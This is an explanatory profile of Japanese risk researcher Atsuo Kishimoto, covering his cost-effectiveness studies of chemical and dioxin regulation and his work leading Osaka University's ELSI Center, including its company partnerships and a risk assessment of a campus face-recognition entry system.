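# Atsuo Kishimoto on Risk Governance, Regulatory Science and the Ethical, Legal and Social Issues of New Technology

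## Who is Atsuo Kishimoto, and what did he bring from risk analysis and regulatory science?

Atsuo Kishimoto (岸本充生, born 1970) is a Japanese economist and risk researcher who joined Osaka University in 2017. He became director of its Research Center on Ethical, Legal and Social Issues (the ELSI Center) when it opened in April 2020. Businesses have since turned to the center for help with AI principles, checklists and privacy reviews, according to Osaka University's *ELSI Co-creation research utilizing knowledge from the humanities and social sciences*. Before this work, Kishimoto spent nearly two decades researching chemicals, nanomaterials and disasters.

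### Basic concepts

Risk assessment means estimating how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. For a chemical, the assessor works out how much of it people take in and what that dose does to them. Economists then add the cost of reducing the risk. Kishimoto (2006) compared the two main ways of doing this in *定量的リスク評価に対応した社会経済分析の方法と課題*, a lecture on socio-economic analysis. Cost-effectiveness analysis divides the cost of a measure by its physical effect, such as tonnes of emissions avoided or years of life gained, so that economists can rank measures. Cost-benefit analysis converts the effect into money as well, so that they can judge each measure on its own by whether its benefits exceed its costs.

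Economists use the "value of a statistical life" to express a lower risk of death in money. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay 3,000 yen to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay 300 million yen to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is 300 million yen. This figure measures the value of a small change in risk spread over many people, not the worth of any particular person.

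Regulatory science turns scientific knowledge into usable rules, standards and safety judgements. ELSI stands for ethical, legal and social issues, the non-technical problems that arise when people develop and use a new technology. The term dates from 1990, when the United States set up a research program alongside the Human Genome Project, the effort to read all human genetic information. The "I" then stood for "implications". In his December 2019 talk *Emerging technologies and the policy vacuum*, Kishimoto recounted that Congress required the project's funders to set aside at least 5% of their external research budget for ELSI. Japanese researchers first used the idea in medicine and the life sciences, and only later for emerging technology in general.

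### Chemicals and the cost of a year of life

Kishimoto received his doctorate in economics from Kyoto University in 1998. *非死亡リスクを組み入れた費用効果分析(1)* (Kishimoto, 1998), an article on including non-fatal risks in cost-effectiveness analysis, examines what analysts miss when they count only deaths or lost years of life. Japanese road deaths fell from 9.2 per 100,000 people in 1992 to 7.9 in 1996, but injuries, which a count of deaths would miss, rose from 678 per 100,000 in 1992 to 742 in 1995. He argued that ranking measures by lives saved is sound only if they all prevent deaths and lesser harms in the same proportion. Medicine had a partial remedy in the quality-adjusted life-year, which weights each year of life between 0 and 1 according to the person's health.

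From 1998 to 2014 he worked at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) and its predecessor, where, according to Osaka University's *KISHIMOTO Atsuo*, he specialized in risk assessment and the economics of environmental, safety and health rules. His study of dioxins, toxic compounds that form when waste burns, is a good example of his method. Japan had more waste incinerators than any other country, and in the 1990s the press reported dioxins in breast milk, blood and vegetables. Some of the reports turned out to be wrong, but worried residents demanded action, and from 1997 the government tightened its emission rules.

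Kishimoto, Oka and colleagues (2001), in *Cost Effectiveness of Reducing Dioxin Emissions from Municipal Solid Waste Incinerators*, estimated the cost per life-year saved by emergency and long-term measures. They estimated annual costs from a telephone survey and model calculations. To estimate the benefits, they first calculated the fall in emissions, then used a mathematical model to estimate the fall in people's exposure. Finally, they estimated the fall in cancer cases using a "cancer slope factor", the extra cancer risk for each unit of dose. The emergency measures cost 7.9 million yen per life-year saved, and the long-term ones cost 150 million yen, about nineteen times as much.

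The estimates depend heavily on the slope factor, as the team warned, because dioxins may cause no cancer below some threshold dose. The team called its figures an upper limit for that reason. That label fits the estimated benefit better than the cost, because if small doses are harmless, the measures saved fewer life-years and each one cost more. The policy clearly cut emissions, though that doesn't settle whether it was worth the cost. Incinerators released 6,505 grams of dioxins in 1997 and 146 grams in 2003, a fall of 98%, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment (2012).

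Answering that question requires comparisons. In *環境・安全・健康規制における規制影響分析はどうあるべきか*, a paper on how Japan should analyze the effects of new regulations, Kishimoto collected such comparisons from his own and other people's studies.

| Measure in Japan | Cost per life-year gained (million yen, unadjusted) |
|---|---|
| Emergency measures at municipal incinerators | 7.9 |
| Mercury-free dry batteries | 22 |
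| Asbestos removal from university classrooms | 36 |
| Long-term measures at municipal incinerators | 150 |
| Less benzene in gasoline | 230 |
| Ending the mercury process for caustic soda | 570 |
| Trihalomethane removal at waterworks | 1,200 to 3,700 |

The only official Japanese value for a life at the time was about 35 million yen, based on insurance payouts and the like. Spread over the roughly 20 years of life that a road death victim loses, it came to between 1.75 and 2.7 million yen per life-year. Every rule on his list cost more than that per life-year saved, even the cheap emergency measures.

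Kishimoto concluded that regulators should aim first for accountability rather than for passing a cost-benefit test. Efficiency is one social value among several, he wrote, and in practice decision-makers often care more about fairness. Officials required to show a net benefit may also adjust their calculations until they get one. An estimate of deaths avoided per year is more informative to the public than a sum in yen, and less uncertain. He therefore wanted ministries to list every expected effect, quantify what they could and describe the rest, so that people who disagreed could see which number they disagreed about. Anyone who wished could then run a cost-benefit analysis on the published figures.

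He also showed that cautious risk estimates can distort priorities. Assessors often choose pessimistic values to protect the most vulnerable, which makes sense for setting a limit but not for ranking substances. In an example from his 2006 lecture, preventing one cancer death appears to cost 300 million yen for substance A and 100 million for substance B, so B should come first. But the assessor has overstated A's danger twofold and B's tenfold. With expected values, the costs become 600 million and 1 billion yen, so A should come first. The cost per death prevented could be much higher in real cases. Past controls on dichloromethane, a solvent, had cost about 714 million yen a year to prevent 0.0013 cancer deaths a year, or about 550 billion yen per death.

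### After March 2011

The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 and the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant led Kishimoto to extend his work from chemicals to radiation and natural disasters. In 2014 he moved to the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Public Policy. His entry (*岸本 充生*) in KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, lists work from these years on mapping national risks and on "Natech" events, which are industrial accidents triggered by natural hazards. He called the 2011 disaster the ultimate Natech because for the first time it combined a tsunami with a nuclear plant, with petrochemical complexes and with a population that depended on cars.

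The Fukushima accident also made safety limits a subject of everyday argument. In 2014 Kishimoto and three co-authors published *基準値のからくり* (roughly, "the workings of standard values"; Murakami, Nagai and colleagues, 2014), a popular paperback on where such limits come from. The preface discusses why Japan set the drinking age at 20. Yamamoto related in a review that 20 was the age of adulthood, and that evidence on alcohol and health had little to do with the choice. The book also explains why the evacuation standard after the accident was 20 millisieverts a year while the decontamination target was 1. In another review, Futatsukawa (2015) reported its closing argument that regulatory science, rather than traditional science, sets such values. Safety in this view means the absence of unacceptable risk, not zero risk, as co-author Murakami (2015) explained. A society therefore has to agree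 on which risks are unacceptable before anyone can measure whether something is safe.

### Between scientific findings and policy

Kishimoto calls the area between scientific findings and decisions "trans-science", a term he took from the American physicist Alvin Weinberg. In 1972 Weinberg used it for questions that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer, such as the effects of low-dose radiation, which might be settled only with unlimited time and money. Scientists who do not know the answer should say so, but officials facing the same uncertainty still have to decide.

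In *科学と政策の間をつなぐために*, a lecture on connecting science and policy, Kishimoto (2020) examined two decisions to show where they depended on judgement. For the pesticide chlorpyrifos, experimenters fed groups of rats 0, 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day for two years. They saw harm at 1 and above, so 0.1 became the "no observed adverse effect level". Regulators divided it by ten because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by ten again because people differ in sensitivity, which gave an acceptable daily intake of 0.001 milligrams per kilogram. Kishimoto objected that the usual Japanese term for the no observed adverse effect level means "non-toxic amount", when the experimenters had only failed to observe harm at the doses they chose and with the number of animals they had. In a parallel study, each group had only four male and four female dogs.

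His other case was a seawall in Miyagi, one of the prefectures that the tsunami hit hardest. The governor said in 2013 that the heights of the prefecture's new seawalls had a proper scientific basis, and Kishimoto traced the calculation for one stretch of coast. Planners chose to guard against tsunamis that come once in several decades to a few hundred years, but not rarer, larger ones. They had about three past heights and one simulated scenario. They took the highest figure, just over 5 meters, and allowed for water piling up against the wall, which gave 8.9 meters. A safety margin of one meter made it 9.9. Under national guidelines, they were also supposed to weigh scenery, cost and public use, but they set the planned height equal to the calculated one. When planners later lowered the wall, Kishimoto asked whether that was a new risk assessment or a decision about how much risk to accept.

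He concluded from these cases that officials should explain the steps between the scientific evidence and the decision. They should stop pretending that the decision follows from science alone, but they also should not just say "we don't know" or "it was a political decision".

### Rules that follow accidents

According to Kishimoto, much regulation skips such steps because authorities write it in a hurry. In Osaka University ELSI Center's *Interview with Kishimoto Atsuo, Director of the ELSI Center (2)* (2021), he said that authorities often fail to respond to risks they could have predicted, then regulate against even very rare events after something goes wrong. Developers also have a reason to stay silent, because if they study a technology's safety, critics take the study as a sign that the technology is dangerous.

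His years at AIST gave him a third complaint, on behalf of industry. Researchers there sometimes had to stop developing a product because they could not persuade their own managers or quality-assurance departments that it was safe. In *Atsuo Kishimoto*, a statement for the University of Tokyo, he wrote that an unclear legal position is itself a business risk, and that rules made in haste tend to be excessive or unnecessary. He later described how the burden of proof had shifted since the last century, when people presumed a new technology safe until evidence showed otherwise. They now presume it dangerous, and some companies ask the government to regulate them so that they can point to a seal of approval.

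In *科学技術イノベーションとエマージングリスク*, a lecture on emerging risks, Kishimoto (2020) explained why regulators wait to act. If an agency looks for a risk and the harm then occurs, critics will accuse it of having known and done nothing. Legislators also expect concrete facts to justify a statute, and an accident provides them, as happened with drones and Japan's aviation law. Successful prevention goes unnoticed because nothing happens.

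Kishimoto was a well-placed observer, but his account is not based on a count of cases, and his own dioxin figures support it only in part. The long-term measures were expensive for what they achieved. But the emergency measures gave the best value in his table, although we would expect them to be the most wasteful if haste were the problem.

As a remedy, Kishimoto proposed finding the gaps early. A "policy vacuum" exists when a new technology makes possible something that no rule or guideline yet covers. In his 2019 talk, he proposed filling it by combining regulatory science, which produces evidence on safety and security, with research into what people ought to value and how they in fact respond. The approach borrows from the regulatory analysis he had long advocated, which involves predicting what happens if nobody acts, setting out several options, estimating the costs and effects of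 each, choosing one, and checking the results afterwards, with the public involved throughout. But it was still largely a plan. In *科学と政策の間のギャップの可視化と橋渡し*, an article prompted by the COVID-19 pandemic, Kishimoto (2021) conceded that outside a few fields no established method connected science to policy. He urged researchers to build the tools in normal times, since nobody can improvise them in an emergency.

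### From life-years to dignity

After moving to Osaka in 2017, Kishimoto turned to big data, biometrics and AI, and so to privacy and human rights, which he acknowledged are harder to quantify. Some of his earlier methods are of little use there. The dioxin study put a number, however shaky, on each step from emissions to dose to cancer to years of life lost. No similar factor exists for converting exposure into a harm such as humiliation, and without a common unit of harm, measures can't be ranked by their cost per unit of harm avoided.

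Other parts of his work on risk apply more easily to ethical, legal and social issues. He had already advised ministries that analysts should describe effects that are hard to measure as concretely as they could. His 2020 lecture on emerging risks treats risk as a product of three things: a cause, such as an earthquake or a cyberattack; the conditions that carry it, such as urbanization or networked devices; and whatever people want to protect, including privacy and dignity as well as life and money. A new risk can therefore appear without any change in the technology, simply because people have come to value something they used to disregard. He gave harassment and inequality as examples.

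This is why he starts by asking what we want to protect. In *No ELSI, no data business* (Kishimoto and Shu, 2020), an interview with a researcher at the advertising company Dentsu, he said that the list of things to protect had grown from life and money to include privacy, human dignity, democracy and rich ecosystems. He still wanted analysts to examine the gray zone between safe and dangerous, using numbers where possible and words otherwise.

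The question does not settle what happens when people answer it differently, and his own example shows how far apart their answers can be. He told Shu that Europeans treat the sale of personal data as a violation of fundamental rights and often compare it to trafficking in organs, while Americans put individual liberty first and see little wrong with selling one's own property. He thought Japan had not yet worked out a principle of its own. Its companies paid attention to the law and public opinion but had never defined what they ought to protect, so each scandal took them by surprise.

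## How did his ideas shape the agenda of Osaka University's ELSI Center?

Kishimoto argued for the ELSI Center by pointing to scandals of this kind, including one in Osaka. In 2014 researchers planned to install more than 90 cameras in the Osaka Station building to record the routes people took through it. They expected no trouble, because the system would not identify anyone. After press reports, people feared that the cameras would track them, and the researchers called off the experiment. An outside review later found that the plan was legal but that the public had received far too little explanation. Kishimoto recounted the case in an interview with Inui (2023).

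In *社会技術としてのELSI対応*, a talk on the center's work, Kishimoto (2025) described inaction as a second failure alongside backlash. Somebody in a company asks, "What if something happens?" Colleagues check what the ministries and competitors are doing, and managers suspend the project until the answer is clear-cut. He attributes both failures to a lack of "social technology", his term for the know-how to close the gap between a technology and society. It includes concepts such as principles of fairness, tools such as risk assessments, and procedures such as ethical checks during development.

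The Osaka Station case fits this diagnosis well, since the reviewers blamed poor explanation. The evidence on inaction is weaker, because Kishimoto illustrated it with typical remarks from a meeting rather than actual cases, and abandoned projects rarely lead to an inquiry.

### Ethics, law and society

Life scientists in Japan had often used "ELSI" to mean everything except the technology, or as another word for bioethics. In *大阪大学 社会技術共創研究センター（通称ELSIセンター）の目指していること*, a talk on the center's aims, Kishimoto (2022) instead treats ethics (E), law (L) and society (S) as three kinds of norms that people live by. "Society" means something like public opinion, which is volatile. Ethics means the norms that people ought to rely on, which are stable in the short term but can change over longer periods. Ideally, they provide the basis for law.

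Ethical, legal and social judgments can conflict in two ways. A project may be legal but fail on ethical or social grounds, as at Osaka Station. Or the public may be willing to accept something that the law does not allow or that lawmakers never anticipated, as with home-sharing, Uber, drones and self-driving cars. Companies used to give up in such cases. Kishimoto thinks they should consider lobbying for new rules, and should propose ethical principles where none exist.

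Kishimoto expects the second situation to be common because of the "pacing problem", technology's tendency to change faster than law can be revised. Machine learning makes this worse, since anyone with a large enough dataset can build a model that at least appears to work. Developers then have to decide which of the things they can do are acceptable. They used to consult the legal department, which follows the courts, and the public relations department, which follows public opinion. But law now lags behind and opinion is hard to predict, so he concludes that ethics has become relatively more important. He told Inui that ethics is stable enough to serve as a compass, even though it is not an eternal truth.

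Kishimoto said that to change the law on the death penalty or same-sex marriage, ethical norms have to change first, and society has to accept the change before that. Ethics therefore depends partly on public opinion, which he considers unreliable. This complicates his division between ethical, legal and social issues, which he himself calls rough. The division helps a company see what kind of problem it has, but it doesn't help the company decide which ethical norms to follow when people disagree.

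### Companies as assessors of their own risks

Kishimoto uses Japan's data protection law to show the consequences for developers. The law originally consisted mostly of formal rules, which made compliance easy to check from the outside. The European Union's data protection regulation relies more on substantive rules, which require a company to weigh interests and keep its data use in proportion to its purpose. Kishimoto sees Japanese law moving in the same direction, above all through a clause added in 2020 that forbids businesses to use personal information in ways that may encourage or induce illegal or improper acts.

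The word "improper" cannot be turned into a checklist. Courts usually settle the meaning of such words case by case, but a company with a new product can't wait for precedents. Kishimoto concludes that developers must assess the risks themselves before release, take countermeasures, and show that no ethically unacceptable risk remains. The clause does not require an assessment, so this duty is his inference. He was more cautious in *How should companies address the growing phenomenon of "consent fatigue"?*, a discussion by Kishimoto, Nagato and Shu (2022), where he said only that the wording leaves room for companies or third parties to judge the companies' conduct.

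The argument extends his earlier work on safety. At AIST he had written a paper on "offensive" risk assessment, meaning taking the initiative. He proposed that developers publish a risk assessment with a new material or technology, instead of rushing to produce one after people raise concerns. He described this in *ELSIというビッグウェーブ、乗りこなせるか？のみ込まれるか？*, a discussion by Shu, Kudo and colleagues (2023), and said he had carried the idea over to "offensive ELSI".

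Kishimoto (2023) pointed out in *人文社会科学の知見を活かしたELSI共創研究*, a short account of the center's research, that most firms have nobody responsible for ethics. He doubts that hiring an eminent ethicist to run an ethics department would help. He thinks top management has to set up a process that covers ethical, legal and social questions together. He is also wary of outside committees, having organized one himself. Companies tend to choose members who won't say no, and somebody must decide who sets the agenda and who can call a meeting. A poorly designed committee becomes "ethics washing", a show of ethics that justifies what the company already wanted to do.

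### From ELSI to responsible research

European researchers developed similar ideas into responsible research and innovation (RRI), which builds foresight, reflection, inclusion and responsiveness into research. Kishimoto wants to apply RRI to the whole life of an AI system, from before research begins to the system's long-term effects. He compares AI with medicine, where researchers face an ethics review, clinical trials, official approval and monitoring after sale.

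Other fields have large gaps. Universities have begun to review the ethics of non-medical research, but systems for teaching or administration usually aren't reviewed because they aren't research. Kishimoto proposes filling the gaps with foresight exercises and technology assessment, which examines a technology's likely effects on society. He had already argued in 2019 that it was a mistake to consider ELSI only when a product is ready, to leave it entirely to humanities scholars, or to treat the legal questions as the most important.

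### How the center works

The center grew out of a study group on data businesses that Osaka University and Dentsu started in September 2019. It opened early in the pandemic, and its members met in person only once before moving online. Its Japanese name means roughly "research center for the co-creation of social technology" and does not include the term ELSI.

The center has three divisions. According to its annual report for the year to March 2025, *年次報告書 2024*, Masaki Fukuda headed the division that studies governance and research methods. Kishimoto headed the one that runs projects with companies and other parts of the university, and Ekou Yagi headed the one that brings citizens' views to industry and government. The divisions had about 20 researchers in total, in fields from robot law and sociology to clinical philosophy and musicology, as well as affiliated and visiting staff. They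 also train people to handle ELSI in their own organizations.

The center created the ELSI NOTE series to publish findings quickly. Kishimoto and Fumiko Kudo, who has a background in law, wrote an early note on COVID-19 contact-tracing apps. They released a first version on 30 April 2020 and revised it as the government published its plans. Version 1.0 came out on 18 June, the day before Japan launched its app, COCOA. Three of the note's ten points concerned privacy and security, and the rest covered wider governance questions. Kishimoto called the note a rush job that turned out to be well timed. He said that many non-profit groups and research institutes would have responded in Europe, but that Japan has few such bodies. He left open how much the note had helped.

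He calls this style of research "agile". The word refers both to speed, as with the center's reports on generative AI, and to a willingness to start without a fixed plan and keep looking for new topics, which is how he has described the work with Mercari, the company behind an online marketplace. The style also lets the center catch up when it learns of a project late. Kishimoto (2025) wrote that he and his colleagues learned of the university's own face-recognition entry system from a press release in December 2023. They contacted the office in charge, assessed the risks within about three months, and have since met its staff every two weeks. This response was fast, but it fell short of his stated ideal, in which ELSI researchers join every project at an early stage.

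### Partnerships with industry

Between April 2020 and March 2025 the center ran ten projects with nine companies and corporate laboratories.

| Partner | Subject |
|---|---|
| Dentsu | Ethical, legal and social issues in data businesses |
| Mercari | Research ethics review, AI ethics, quantum technology, the gender pay gap |
| NEC | A guide and risk assessment method for face recognition |
| NHK's research laboratories | A handbook for the broadcaster's researchers |
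| Ricoh | Governance of digital services that involve people |
| PwC Consulting (two projects) | Responsible quantum technology; public attitudes to new food technology |
| Kumonos | Guidelines for 3D virtual spaces |
| Mitsubishi Electric | Risk assessment for uses of generative AI |
| NTT's social informatics laboratories | ELSI in business risk assessment |

The Dentsu partnership is an example of such work. In 2020 the center, Dentsu and the Osaka Metro rail group formed a study group on Osaka Metro's use of personal data. It met ten times between June and November, according to Kishimoto's history of the center, *ELSIセンター 概要説明・これまでの歩み*. Osaka Metro then adopted five principles, which commit it to obey the law and respect human rights, respect customers' wishes, manage data strictly, be transparent, and review its practice.

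Mercari became the center's largest partner. Its research arm, mercari R4D, started joint research with the center in 2020, first on ethical guidelines for research and development and later on subjects such as quantum technology. The partners interviewed university students and found that few knew any quantum science, and that some had seen the word "quantum" in spiritual writing and thought it sounded dubious. The team also made a card game about the long-term development of quantum technology.

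On 1 July 2025 the two organizations opened a joint laboratory inside the center. Osaka University had 24 joint laboratories with companies that January, and this was its first in the humanities and social sciences. Kishimoto (2025) introduced the laboratory in a talk, *大阪大学ELSIセンターの紹介・協働研究所設置の趣旨説明*, and listed topics such as the ethics of marketplaces where consumers sell to each other and the meaning of "value circulation", a phrase from Mercari's mission. Mercari R4D offers the company as a place for fieldwork, and the results are to be published academically.

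Staff also move between the center and its partners. NEC seconded a researcher to Osaka from May 2023 to March 2025, and the center's Konomi Higo worked at Mercari under a joint appointment (Kinoshita, 2025).

### Company money and independence

This closeness raises the question of whether the center can still criticize its partners. Kishimoto admitted to Inui that drafting guidelines and training employees resembles consulting, but said the center's researchers are not consultants. He said they study the problem with the company's staff, who learn to handle such issues themselves, rather than simply delivering an analysis and leaving. He added that the researchers publish what they find because the research is joint rather than commissioned.

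The distinction is less clear in practice. The annual report classes the Dentsu project as commissioned research, but Kishimoto and two colleagues published a journal article on it in 2022. In *The Role of Humanities and Social Sciences Researchers in Industry-Academia Joint Research* (2024), Shikano, Higo and colleagues, who took part in the Mercari partnership, examined what scholars like themselves contributed to it. These papers let outsiders see the work, but they are not independent evaluations.

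Critics of the American ELSI program use the mocking word "ELSIfication" for the danger that scholars who ought to question science will accept its money, grow close to the developers and become less critical. In his 2022 talk, Kishimoto agreed that a humanities scholar with a weak position in a large science project can hardly call for a halt. He said conflicts of interest come with the field, so researchers must always keep them in mind. While the university was planning the center, some people feared that it would become a servant of the sciences. Kishimoto didn't entirely deny this. He replied that scientists won't listen to scholars who seem useless to them, so he would pretend to be a servant while bringing in the values of the humanities and helping to set the direction of the work.

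His colleagues offered more practical answers. Kudo pointed out that lawyers who investigate corporate scandals face the same pressure to go easy on the client, and that bar associations have issued guidelines for them. Ethicists have no comparable professional body. She also thought the right distance depends on the task, so an adviser can join the team while it develops a product but should stand apart when investigating an accident. Shu, the Dentsu researcher, warned against relying on a single ethicist and wanted permanent institutions instead.

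These suggestions are more useful than Kishimoto's advice to stay alert, because knowing about a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. Publication is a better safeguard, but Kishimoto has described the rule as disclosure "as far as possible", which leaves room to withhold things. Neither he nor his colleagues described a case in which the center told a paying partner to drop a project, which would be the hardest test.

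### Kishimoto's part and his colleagues'

In talks and articles under his name alone, Kishimoto diagnosed backlash and inaction, separated E, L and S, and emphasized assessing risks in advance. Other ideas have mixed origins. He traced "offensive ELSI" to his work at AIST, while Shu traced it to "offensive legal affairs", a fashionable phrase for company lawyers who help to shape a business rather than just restrain it. Shu also argued that scholars should work with a company's staff to adjust its plans instead of approving or rejecting them from outside. Kishimoto summed this up as "co-creation" rather than "supervision".

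Other people do much of the center's research. Kishimoto wrote or co-wrote five of the 16 ELSI NOTEs published in the year to March 2025, two of them alone. Takuto Enomoto wrote the note on the history of RRI. Yusuke Shikano works on "ethics by design", or considering ethics from the start of development, and led the Japanese adaptation of the Moral-IT Deck, a tool for assessing a technology's impact. In a profile of Shikano's research, Osaka University (2026) presents ELSI as a chance to create value as well as a risk. This differs slightly from Kishimoto's emphasis, which is more on risk assessment.

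The most recent notes cover varied subjects. Kishimoto wrote two in late 2025 about Expo 2025 in Osaka. In February 2026, other researchers published one on compensation for dismissal and another on measuring people's values about AI in healthcare, according to the Osaka University ELSI Center.

The format can still be fast. Kudo (2026) published *AI相談・通報・事件報道をめぐる論点整理*, a note on seeking help from AI, on 29 May, four days after an arrest. According to press reports, a young woman had asked ChatGPT about violence at home and it had directed her to a child guidance center, whose staff called the police. The arrest surprised her, and strangers then attacked her online. Kudo argued against simply adding more warnings to the chatbot's answers, because they could deter people in danger from seeking help. She proposed explaining the possible consequences in stages and giving people more support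 after the authorities step in. She also noted that the facts were not yet settled, a limitation of publishing so early.

The center has also joined AIOLIA, a project in the European Union's research program. The project aims to turn AI ethics into training and everyday practice. Alexei Grinbaum of the French atomic energy commission (CEA) leads the project, which runs from February 2025 to January 2028. Osaka University is one of 20 participating organizations, and the center lists Kishimoto and three colleagues as project members.

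### Is ELSI too broad?

The center needs a broad definition of ELSI to cover such a wide agenda, and Osaka University ELSI Center's *What is ELSI?* counts "all non-technical issues" as ELSI. In November 2026, webあかし, the web magazine of the publisher Akashi Shoten, criticized this kind of definition in an article on ELSI and digital constitutionalism, the effort to apply constitutional values to digital society. The article, *第12回 ELSIとデジタル立憲主義*, warns that researchers must make clear what each perspective is for, or they may carry out vague ELSI studies that merely help developers evade responsibility.

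The article suggests making ELSI research a condition for some technology projects. According to the article, this would require deciding which projects need it, given their effect on basic rights and how far the harm could be undone, and which issues the researchers should study and in what spirit. It would also require deciding who pays for the research and protects its independence, and whether the findings can force developers to change or stop a project or only point out problems.

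Kishimoto's existing work answers some of this. His scheme gives ethics, law and public opinion distinct roles. Enomoto distinguishes ELSI as a set of issues from ELSI as an activity, and defines RRI as one way of tackling those issues. The article adopts these distinctions. Kishimoto's approach would be to screen projects by risk to decide which need the most attention, as he has proposed for consent to data use.

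He has said much less about binding force. He wants developers to show that no unacceptable risk remains, but has not said who could reject their answer. He recognizes that an outside committee needs clearly defined powers, yet his proposals rely mainly on companies' willingness to examine themselves. A legal duty would also cover unwilling companies, although, according to the article, lawmakers would first have to justify imposing it.

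## How does he assess the risks of a particular AI or data system?

Kishimoto wants developers to show before release that no unacceptable risk remains, and the center's most detailed published attempt to show this concerns its own university. On 11 December 2023, Osaka University (2023) announced that from April people would be able to open doors at 26 places on campus by showing their faces to a camera, using technology from the electronics company NEC. The center learned of the plan from this press release, and the office in charge then asked it for an assessment. Kishimoto recalled that about ten people worked on it from January to March 2024. A trial began in June at 27 places, and Kishimoto, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) published the assessment that month as ELSI NOTE 43, *大阪大学における全学DX推進施策のリスクアセスメント*.

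### Why assess a door system?

The university wanted to replace its keys and magnetic cards, which people often lost or damaged, and the handwritten records of who had borrowed them. The plan did not have to go to an ethics committee, because research ethics review does not cover teaching or administration. In a talk in March 2025, Kishimoto suggested that these activities may have the fewest safeguards, since a university can introduce AI there without people knowing. For example, even the university's own specialists in such questions had heard about the entry system late.

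The center also had a suitable method ready, having studied the responsible use of face recognition with NEC since July 2022. In 2023, Tanaka, Kishimoto and colleagues described the first stage, which examined three services in the resort town of Shirahama: an airport screen that greeted registered visitors, a camera that rated people's smiles, and a system for paying and receiving coupons by face. In workshops, researchers and outside experts imagined people who would use each service and people who wouldn't, then discussed how the service might affect them.

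The team drew up ten questions from these discussions, such as whether face recognition is necessary and whether a service is fair to people who can't or won't use it. Many of the questions have no yes-or-no answer, so the partners developed a way to rate how serious each shortcoming is. They finished a prototype in December 2023.

### What could go wrong, and for whom

The assessors first considered whether the system needed a full assessment, a step known as threshold analysis. They decided it did because the technology was new to the university, used sensitive data and would operate where many kinds of people came and went.

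The next step is to list what people want to protect. The center's list includes health, property, privacy, dignity, freedom, time, convenience and relationships. Each item needs its own measure of harm. Loss of time might be measured by the opportunities a person misses, and loss of freedom by how much people change their behavior because they feel watched. The assessors can check some things against data, such as how often the software makes a mistake, but they have to predict how people will feel.

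They also traced the data. A user agrees to a privacy policy and uploads a photograph, which is stored on the university's server and in NEC's cloud service. At the door, software extracts facial features from the camera image and compares them with those of the stored photograph, and the door unlocks if the match is close enough. The university planned to delete the camera images after about two weeks. Registration was optional, and people could keep using their cards.

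Students and staff were the main users, but the assessors also considered children at the campus nursery, canteen workers, contractors, neighbors, applicants and hospital patients. Each assessor listed possible harms, who would suffer them and what those people would lose. They merged the resulting 57 risks into 13. By far the largest of these, with 21 entries, was poor explanation. For instance, people might believe the university was tracking them or had abolished the cards. Other risks included impersonation, excessive storage of data and the exclusion of people who could not read Japanese. The assessors left out cybersecurity, which the university handled separately, and future uses such as library loans.

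### The four-by-four matrix

The assessors scored each risk's impact and likelihood from 1 to 4, then multiplied the two. They agreed beforehand on what the scores meant. For human rights and privacy, they judged impact by mental distress and likelihood by the share of people affected.

| Impact | Under 1% of people (1) | 1% or more (2) | 10% or more (3) | 50% or more (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreparable damage (4) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
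| Damage that needs treatment (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Temporary damage (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Slight discomfort (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The university must act on risks that score 8 or more and should act as far as possible on those that score 3 to 6. Action is optional for scores of 1 or 2. For each risk, the group discussed and scored the worst case it considered reasonable, assuming that the cards would remain in use. Four risks scored in the top band, eight in the middle and one in the bottom.

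The assessors then proposed twelve countermeasures and scored every risk again as if the university had adopted them all. This second score measures the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after countermeasures. This time no risk was in the top band. For example, a risk with an impact of 2 and a likelihood of 4 would score 8. A countermeasure that halved the likelihood would lower the score to 4, and the university would no longer have to do more.

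### Three risks from first score to last

The camera may misidentify people by rejecting a registered person, who then arrives late for a class or meeting, or by accepting a stranger. The assessors proposed a notice with a contact address at each camera and the existing card as a fallback, and concluded that these measures would lower the risk. But they help mainly with the first kind of error, because the card can't keep out a stranger whom the software has already let in. The report gives no measured error rate for the installed system, so readers can't tell how much this limitation matters.

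One risk the assessors initially rated high was that staff would not consent freely. Staff might register because their workplace was promoting the system and their colleagues had all signed up. The assessors proposed briefings and a rule against departments using registration or usage rates as performance targets. They expected the risk score to fall by a large amount and attributed this to the briefings. The ban on targets seems more relevant, since an employee who fully understands the system may still feel unable to refuse.

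The other risk they singled out as high was resentment at a system introduced without consultation. Besides briefings, they recommended a website, a contact desk and talks with the people affected before the launch, and they expected this risk to fall sharply too. However, the university had already announced the system and its supplier, so people could more easily influence how it would operate than whether it would be introduced. The first of the center's ten questions is whether face recognition is necessary, but none of the 13 risks directly concerns that.

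The university carried out at least some of the proposals. Osaka University's *OUID 顔写真登録 操作マニュアル* (2024) explains how to register a photograph, and the center presented its assessment at an online briefing. But the team's report does not record which of the twelve measures the university adopted, and it lists no measures for pranks at the cameras or for passers-by who appear in the pictures.

### How much do the scores mean?

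Kishimoto and his colleagues concluded that the system probably posed no unacceptable risk, and warned that they could assess only the risks they could imagine. They did not present their scores as measurements. *AI時代のパーソナルデータ利活用の勘どころ* (Tsujimura, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2025), a guide to using personal data that Kishimoto co-wrote, describes such an assessment as a subjective forecast and a review after launch as essential, both to find risks that the assessors missed and to check their estimates.

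With the matrix, assessors can compare harms that have no common unit, which they could not do with Kishimoto's earlier cost-effectiveness methods. But it can understate severe harm to a small share of users. About 30,000 people were eligible to use the system, so "under 1%" could mean almost 300 of them. If they all suffered irreparable damage, the score would be 4, and the university would only have to act "as far as possible". Temporary distress for half of the users would score 8 and make action compulsory. A separate rule for irreparable harm would solve this.

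Scoring the worst case also makes the ranking of risks unreliable if assessors exaggerate some risks more than others, a problem Kishimoto pointed out for chemicals in 2006. This matters less when the aim is to find any risk that is still too high, but assessors also use the scores to decide where to focus their effort.

The assessors came from ethics, sociology, economics, engineering, agriculture and pharmacy, among other fields. This variety helped them think of many risks, but they were all members of the center. The canteen workers and hospital patients on their list did not take part in the scoring.

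A review after launch could correct such errors, but the Osaka University ELSI Center mentions no such review of the entry system in its annual report for the year to March 2025. The center's members did look for risks in the university's digital ID cards before they came into use in January 2025, and commented on the terms of use.

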